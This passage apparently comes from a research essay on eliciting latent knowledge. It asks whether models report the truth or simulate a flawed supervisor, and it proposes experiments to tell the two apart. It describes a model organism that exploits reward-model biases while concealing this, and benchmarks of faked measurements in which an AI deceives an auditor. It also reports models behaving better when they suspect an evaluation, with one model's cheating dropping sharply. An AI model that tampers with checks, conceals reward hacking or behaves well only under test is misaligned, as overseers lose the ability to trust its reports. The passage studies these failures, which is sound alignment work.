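Some concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's network later in training. As AlphaZero grew stronger, probes got better and then worse at predicting Stockfish's score for threats. After about 100,000 training steps, they also got worse at predicting Stockfish's score for material (the total value of the pieces) from AlphaZero's later layers. AlphaZero may still have been tracking the pieces, since Stockfish's scores are rough formulas and a stronger player may have better ones. But when McGrath and colleagues looked for patterns in the later layers without using human concepts, they couldn't explain most of what they found.

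*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, and searched for directions that were consistently stronger along AlphaZero's preferred line of play than along a worse one. They kept those that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than they fitted grandmasters' games.

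Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

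The players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. With so few players and no comparison group, this is only a proof of concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

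The new concepts mostly combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, then gave up its queen for two lesser pieces and a long-term advantage. But the study kept only concepts that another network could learn, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, so it can't be used to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people would be unable to learn.

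### Extra concepts and missing concepts

A model is hard to translate when it lacks concepts that people have. The grandmaster study shows that a model can have concepts beyond those people have, which does not imply that it would be hard to translate.

People who can't understand why AlphaZero sacrificed its queen can still check whether White has a queen as easily as before. Similarly, a predictor might represent a fact about transistors that no person knows, and predict that a plan will exploit it to corrupt the camera's memory. If the predictor still has a variable for the diamond's location, the translator can read it without explaining anything about transistors. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator would miss such an attack. Concepts that people lack therefore make it more important to get the translator rather than the human simulator, but they don't by themselves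 make translation harder.

The atom-level predictor is the opposite case. It might contain no information about the vault that would surprise a physicist, yet its translator has to do a lot of computation because the predictor lacks the concept of a diamond. Whether a concept is missing is partly a matter of degree, since recovering it might take one feature, a short calculation, or a very long one.

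A more capable model may replace a human concept with a better one. Something like this may have happened to Stockfish's measure of threats, which is only a rough guide to good play. "White has a queen" is much less likely to be replaced, because any player has to keep track of it. "The diamond is in the room" seems more like the queen, because many later events depend on where the diamond is. A very capable model might have little use for "This company is well run", which seems more like the measure of threats. If so, the concepts in the plain factual questions that worst-case ELK focuses on are among the most likely to survive.

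### Whether language models are a fair sample

Most of the evidence for benign generalization comes from language models, whose training favors learning human concepts unusually strongly. To predict when someone will write "diamond", a model needs some representation of what people use the word for. ARC's predictor learns from video and actions instead of text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers had hardly studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions.

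The training method can affect how well people understand a vision model's features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six models. People saw examples of what activates an internal feature, then clicked where they thought it would appear in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, a model trained on human category labels scored 86, while four newer general-purpose models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Two of those four had learned from pictures paired with text, so exposure to human language didn't guarantee features that people could understand. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict its score either. This is evidence against the idea that capability itself makes a model's concepts alien to people, though six models are too few to settle it.

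Developers' choices may also make today's models look more human than future ones will be. Huh and colleagues note that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures might find shortcuts that have little to do with how anything else represents the world. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, could take far less computation than training one that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Specialised scientific models may therefore be the first to lack human concepts.

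Developers are also training general-purpose models more by reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than resemblance to human text. AlphaZero learned this way from the start and still acquired many human concepts, so reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent a model from learning them. A language model already has human concepts when reinforcement learning begins, and it needs them to understand requests, which is a good reason to expect the next few generations to keep most of them.

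A model could keep human concepts for dealing with people and use different ones for everything else. It might use "diamond" to follow instructions and predict what people will say, while predicting what happens in the vault in some other way. A probe for "diamond" in such a model could easily find the concept that tracks what people believe. So researchers who find a human concept inside a model also have to check that the model uses it to predict what happens in the vault.

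## Experiments that would tell the possibilities apart

The dispute is about how a reporter answers when its supervisor is wrong, the model's latent knowledge is correct, and simulating the supervisor would be easy. Most existing experiments meet only some of these conditions. With some care, researchers could create all three with current models.

### What the experiment has to arrange

The experimenter must know the truth in cases that the supervisor gets wrong, and should score the reporter on those cases alone. Suppose a supervisor is right on 90% of the test questions, and two students are each right on 95% of those. On the questions the supervisor gets wrong, one student is right 78% of the time, so it mostly reports the truth, while the other is right 22% of the time, so it mostly repeats the supervisor's answers. Their overall accuracies differ only modestly, at 93.3% and 87.7%.

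Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice here because a student that is wrong where its supervisor is wrong must have given the supervisor's answer, whether it is confused or simulating the supervisor. With four possible answers, a confused student would spread its mistakes over the three wrong ones, while a simulator would mostly pick the supervisor's. The experimenter also needs to train a copy of the student on correct labels to measure the ceiling on its performance.

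Simulating the supervisor also has to be easy. If the student has no practical way to predict the supervisor's mistakes, a truthful answer shows only that translation was easier than something very hard. The experimenter can check how predictable the mistakes are by training another copy of the student to predict the supervisor's verdicts and counting how many of the mistakes it anticipates.

Pretraining leakage is harder to rule out. A model that has read thousands of solved problems of one kind has had practice at reporting the truth about that kind, even if the test questions are new. Using questions about a world with invented rules reduces this risk.

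To test the worry about ontology mismatch, an experimenter needs a way to widen the gap between the predictor's concepts and the supervisor's while keeping the questions the same.

Finally, the experiment needs a positive control. A chemist testing water for arsenic also tests a sample known to contain arsenic. The equivalent here is a student deliberately trained to simulate the supervisor. If the experiment can't identify that student, its failure to find simulators elsewhere isn't evidence that there are none.

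The control has to do more than repeat memorised mistakes. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits the biases of reward models while concealing that it does so. The original version was trained on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, then trained to exploit 47 of them, and it exploited the other five as well. A simulator should behave in roughly this way, since it would copy kinds of mistakes that its training labels never contained.

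### Detecting faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several checks can all pass even though the task has failed. These datasets are the closest thing to a working SmartVault.

The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs. Each one starts with a vault, a list containing a Diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" then take a few actions that may change the list. Three measurements at the end check whether the shiniest item has a shine of 5, the hardest has a hardness of 5, and the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the shine reading and the description and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements are still positive.

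Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The vault dataset had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs for training. About 10% of the untrusted programs were fake positives, where every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone.

Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements. This makes it very easy for the model to simulate a supervisor, because it already predicts the readings, and a supervisor who sees three positive ones will conclude that the diamond is safe. The task is to build a detector that scores real positives above fake ones, without correct labels for any of the untrusted programs.

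One approach is to train a probe on the trusted programs, which is ARC's easy-case strategy. Roger and colleagues also tried some less obvious probes:

- *Evidence of tampering:* the probe learns to pick out programs whose measurements disagree. Botched tampering often fools only some of the checks, so the signs of a botched attempt might also reveal a successful one.
- *Dirtiness:* the probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
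- *Concept erasure:* before training the probe on trusted programs, the researchers delete the direction in the activations that best reflects the predicted measurements.

For the last of these, let *n* be a vector of length 1 pointing from the average activation on untrusted programs with any negative measurement to the average on those with all positive ones. Each activation *z* becomes

*z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *n*) *n*

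If *n* is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The probe can no longer use the first coordinate, which carried the predicted measurements, so it has to use some other feature to separate safe diamonds from stolen ones.

On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. (The paper is inconsistent about how well they did. In one place it has none of them coming close to a probe trained on correct labels, and in another it has all four nearly matching it.)

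The other datasets were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target, and in some of them the system planned to deceive an auditor. GPT-4 also judged what the auditor would find and whether the system would really make the money. Probes trained only on the trusted stories, which were easy cases with clean labels, generalized in the wrong direction. They did worse than chance, tending to score fake successes above real ones. The probe for evidence of tampering did best but was still far from perfect.

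In a dataset of programs that pass all their tests, no technique was significantly better than the baselines at identifying the incorrect ones. This is weaker evidence about reporters, because the model was poor at judging the programs even after training on correct labels.

Tampering may also be easier to detect than other things a model knows. Failed attempts leave traces, and a real diamond makes the checks agree for a different reason than faked readings do. Roger and colleagues didn't test the detectors against a search for programs that would get past them, which would matter a great deal in practice.

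Later work has mostly pursued a related idea called mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where a model seems to reach its output in an unusual way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on quirky models. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead tests how far a model's behaviour on a new input can be traced to trusted data. In language models with backdoors (planted behaviours activated by a hidden trigger), the method's AUROC was consistently 0.98 or higher. However, a planted backdoor may be much more distinctive than a reporter that has learned to simulate people, and the evidence for other kinds of anomaly is still preliminary.

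### Describing the supervisor to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. In deployment, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator that the model never encountered in training.

One of its two experiments used single-digit sums. A user proposes an answer, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model says whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*:

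| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | the larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
| User is wrong | *s* | 1 |

When *s* is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than correcting it. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt included its value. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with *s* = 0.

| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
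|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the bottom row combine two very different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, while in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. The runs differed only in their random seed.

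In the other experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on political articles written from four slanted perspectives, with each article's slant described in the prompt. When the prompt then asked for an unbiased article, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions. But the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop that the slanted articles would otherwise have caused. The grader was also closely related to the model that wrote the training articles.

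Neither experiment separates translation from simulation. In the arithmetic task, a model would be honest at *s* = 0 just by giving whatever answer the described evaluator would reward, because training had already rewarded honesty whenever *s* was below 1. The method depends on this, since it tries to make simulation safe by changing whom the model simulates.

Describing a perfect evaluator in the prompt works for single-digit sums if the model responds to the description, because the model knows what such an evaluator would say. In the SmartVault case, the prompt would have to describe an evaluator who knows everything the predictor knows. The model might instead simulate the most careful person it can imagine, like the one in ARC's example of the hundred software flaws.

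### How the existing experiments compare

The table compares the main experiments with the requirements. "Simulator detectable" means the experiment included a case where copying or simulation would show up, or did.

| Experiment | Truth known where supervisor errs | Simulation easy | Free of leakage | Concept gap varied | Simulator detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training on language tasks | Yes | Mostly not | No | No | Not in the basic version |
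| Weak label placed in the prompt | Yes | Yes, by copying a word | No | No | Yes |
| AlexNet supervising image models | Yes | Not shown | Largely | No | No |
| Quirky models, by Mallen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |
| Professor's opinion in the prompt, by Canavan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by copying | No | No | Yes |
| Vault programs, by Roger and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through fine-tuning | Partly | No | Yes |
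| Sums with a described evaluator | Yes | Yes, from the description | No | No | Yes |

Some of these judgements are debatable, but the ones in the concept gap column are clear. Researchers have often varied the gap in *ability* between supervisor and student, but none of these experiments varied how far the student's concepts were from the supervisor's, which is the variable ARC's argument depends on most. The experiments in which simulation was easiest also tended to make it artificially easy, by putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt.

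### Giving the student practice at simulation

An experimenter could give a student the kind of practice with an artificial supervisor that pretraining gives language models with people:

1. Build a supervisor that makes systematic mistakes, such as a model that judges insurance claims after reading only half of each file.
2. Continue the student's pretraining on the supervisor's written judgements of other claims, using none for one student, 10,000 for another and 100,000 for a third.
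3. Fine-tune every student on claims that the supervisor judged correctly, without mentioning the supervisor in the prompt.
4. Test the students on new claims that the supervisor gets wrong.

All the fine-tuning labels are correct, and the students differ only in how much practice they have had at simulating the supervisor.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look on 1,000 test claims with four possible verdicts. Each of the last two columns gives the percentages of true verdicts, the supervisor's verdicts and other wrong verdicts, in that order.

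| Judgements read in pretraining | Supervisor's mistakes the student can predict when asked | If truth stays easier to learn | If simulation takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 80 / 12 / 8 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| 10,000 | 65% | 79 / 13 / 8 | 55 / 37 / 8 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 78 / 14 / 8 | 22 / 72 / 6 |

When a model has had no practice at simulation, as in most weak-to-strong experiments, the two hypotheses predict the same result. Their predictions diverge only as simulation becomes easier.

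Suppose the positive control, a student trained to simulate the supervisor, gives the true verdict 4% of the time on these claims, and a student trained with correct labels on claims like these gives it 90% of the time. The experimenter can then place each result between the two:

score = (true verdicts − simulator's true verdicts) / (ceiling − simulator's true verdicts)

In the bottom row, this is (78 − 4) / (90 − 4) = 0.86 if truth stays easier, and (22 − 4) / (90 − 4) = 0.21 if simulation takes over. Sampling error on 1,000 claims is a point or two. Differences between training runs could be far larger, as the three failed runs in the arithmetic experiment suggest, so each row needs more than one student.

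Reading 100,000 flawed judgements might also damage the student's knowledge of insurance. The ceiling would then fall, and mistakes other than the supervisor's would probably become more common. To test for this, another group of students could read judgements by a different flawed supervisor whose verdicts often contradict the fine-tuning labels. Simulating that supervisor would not fit the labels, so any drop in this group would probably come from lost knowledge.

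If the students that had read 100,000 judgements still answered truthfully, pessimists could no longer explain the benign results by saying that small models are hard to imitate. If those students gave the supervisor's verdicts instead, we could infer much less about human supervisors from the existing results with weak-model supervisors.

### Clean labels against flawed ones

The same set-up can separate the effect of labelling errors from the effect of easy simulation. One group of students gets only correct labels, a second gets labels that include the supervisor's mistakes, and a third gets labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random.

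- If students stay truthful after both correct labels and the supervisor's mistakes, the bias towards truth is strong, at least in these models.
- If they stay truthful only after correct labels, the effort that developers put into cleaning their data is worth a great deal.
- If they follow the supervisor even after correct labels, training has settled the tie in the simulator's favour. Cleaner data wouldn't help, and ARC's worry would have its first clear example.

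Varying the number of labels would also test the rough calculation from the start, which weighs a fixed bias towards translation against a growing number of learnable errors. Suppose students trained on 1,000 labels switch to simulation once 40 labels (4%) are wrong. If the calculation is right, students trained on 10,000 labels should also switch at about 40 wrong labels, or 0.4%. If they switch at 400 instead, which is again 4%, then the *share* of wrong labels matters rather than the number, and collecting more data of the same quality wouldn't make honesty less likely.

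The test claims should include kinds of mistake that were absent from the fine-tuning labels. A student that has learned "tell the truth, except about flood damage" will copy only the supervisor's mistakes about floods, while a student that simulates the supervisor will also copy its mistakes about fires.

Another group could get extra training on questions that nobody can label, with a penalty for answers that are implausible or contradict one another. In the discussion of *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, his proposal for such experiments, Paul Christiano hoped that with enough checks, telling the truth might become the easiest way to pass them all. A critic thought the checks would leave every level of accuracy possible, from complete honesty to coherent answers that are often wrong, and gave them less than a 1% chance of working without generalization from labelled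 questions. Christiano replied that nobody had really tried. Running the checks with and without labels would test both views.

They also disagreed about what would count as success. The critic put the probability of a negative result above 80%, partly because a model that gave plausible but wrong answers a substantial fraction of the time would count as a failure. Christiano held that a method meant to keep working indefinitely should produce answers that reflect everything the system knows. A student that scored 0.86 in the insurance experiment would satisfy most optimists but fail Christiano's standard. Researchers should agree on the threshold before they see the results.

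### Predictors that have not learned from people

Using insurance claims doesn't solve the leakage problem, and it still involves human concepts. A predictor trained on an artificial world could avoid both problems, and ARC's example of Conway's Game of Life suggests how.

As in that example, the predictor would track every cell, while the supervisor would see only how many cells were on in each block. The supervisor would answer questions such as "Is there a drifting object in block 7?" To make the supervisor easy to simulate, the experimenter could include its past reports in the data the predictor learns to forecast. The reporter would train on cases where the counts lead the supervisor to the right answer. The test would use pairs of patterns with the same history of counts, where only one pattern in each pair contains the object.

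The experimenter can widen the concept gap by making the objects larger, say from 5 cells to 50 and then 500. The question stays the same, but if ARC's argument is right, translation gets much harder while simulation stays about as hard as before.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a predictor with limited computing power will learn to track objects of every size, because following one object takes less computation than following 500 cells. The reporter should then be accurate for large objects as well as small ones. If ARC's argument about the computation needed for translation applies, the reporter should be accurate for small objects but move towards the supervisor's answers for large ones. If even a reporter trained on correct answers can't find the large objects, the predictor may not represent them in a usable form, and a wrong answer wouldn't show that the reporter had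 failed to report information available in the predictor.

A game-playing network trained by self-play would be a more realistic predictor. A beginner could label Go positions by whether a group of stones looks safe, while a much stronger program gave the experimenter the correct labels. The concept gap is harder to vary here, though researchers could compare networks from early and late in training. AlphaZero's later layers became harder to read in terms of some human concepts as it improved, so the late network may provide a wider gap. But the late network would also contain more information about Go, so the experimenter would have to compare each reporter with its own network's ceiling.

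### Looking for a crossing point

These experiments can be useful even if they don't find a simulator. Researchers could measure how easily models of several sizes learn each way of answering, and see whether the difference shrinks as models get larger.

For each size, they would train one copy on correct answers to questions that the supervisor gets wrong, and another on the supervisor's answers to the same questions. The measure is how many examples each copy needs to reach 90% agreement with its labels on new questions. Suppose the results were:

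| Parameters | Examples needed to learn the truth | Examples needed to learn the supervisor's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 200 | 4,000 |
| 10 billion | 180 | 1,600 |
| 100 billion | 162 | 640 |

Truth is easier to learn at every model size here, so an ordinary test of generalization would probably give benign results. But each tenfold increase in size cuts the examples needed for simulation by 60% and those needed for truth by only 10%. If that continued, simulation would become easier to learn than truth at about 5 trillion parameters.

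An optimist would expect the lines to stay apart or move further apart as larger models represent truth more clearly. Either result would be much more informative than another benign score, because it would be evidence about whether today's models would show signs of a coming flip. The earlier Bayesian example depended heavily on that question.

Extrapolating these lines is risky. If the examples needed for simulation fell by 50% at each step instead of 60%, the crossing point would move from 5 trillion parameters to about 125 trillion. The number of examples is also only a proxy for whatever decides between two solutions that fit the data equally well. The forecast would be more credible if the same method worked at a smaller scale. To test this, researchers could use a supervisor simple enough for the lines to cross among existing models, predict the size at which students will switch,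 and check whether they do.

### Testing a model when nobody knows the answer

The experiments so far require the experimenter to know the truth. An experimenter might be able to catch a simulator without knowing the truth by changing what the model believes about its supervisor. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* describes a similar method for a different purpose. The method trains copies of a model on synthetic documents that give them different beliefs, then compares how they behave.

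To adapt this to ELK, researchers could convince one copy that its supervisors believe a certain kind of camera never fails, convince another that they believe it fails constantly, and ask both the same questions about the vault. The two copies should give the same answers if they are direct translators, because the state of the diamond doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the camera, and different answers if they are simulators. If one copy reported the diamond safe on 85% of nights and the other on 40%, researchers could tell that something was wrong even without knowing where the diamond was.

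The documents would have to make clear that the supervisors' belief was not evidence about the camera, for example because it came from a mistaken manual. Otherwise an honest model might reasonably change its mind about the camera. The method's developers say they did little to explore how general it is, though they suggest also applying it to sycophancy. A commenter on their work expects training on fake documents to stop working on more capable models with a more coherent picture of the world.

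### What experiments can't settle

No number of benign results can prove a worst-case claim. If a reporter gives no dishonest answers on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate of dishonesty on cases of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. That bound is not guaranteed to hold for other kinds of cases or for the next model. But a simulator in the Game of Life experiment would be a real example of a failure that ARC has so far described only on paper, though people could still argue about how often it would occur in practice.

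The models that matter most may also not exist yet. If the lines cross at a size that nobody has trained, researchers can see them converging but can't observe the switch. They would have to repeat the experiments on each new model before developers relied on its answers, perhaps with only weeks to do it. Researchers can run artificial supervisors on both old and new models, which at least makes the results comparable.

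Because of the first requirement, that the experimenter know the truth, the test can include only questions that somebody can check. A capable model might learn to answer honestly when a question looks checkable and to simulate its supervisor otherwise, and it would pass every such test. Changing the model's beliefs about its supervisor is one of the few approaches that could also work on questions nobody can check.

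Models are also getting better at recognising tests in general. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

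Models sometimes behave differently when they consider that they might be in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's published finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge using readings of the model's internals concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

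In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, and added one line to the prompt to tell them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

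Researchers could use the same method in an ELK experiment by asking each question with and without such a line. If a reporter repeats its supervisor's mistakes less often when told it is in a test, its ordinary benign results deserve less trust. But the comparison needs a condition in which the model doesn't suspect a test, which is hard to create for a model that suspects one 96% of the time. Small pretrained models are much less likely to suspect a test, so they are better for measuring how the difficulty of translation and simulation changes. For the most capable models, good behaviour in a test they recognise is weak evidence by itself.
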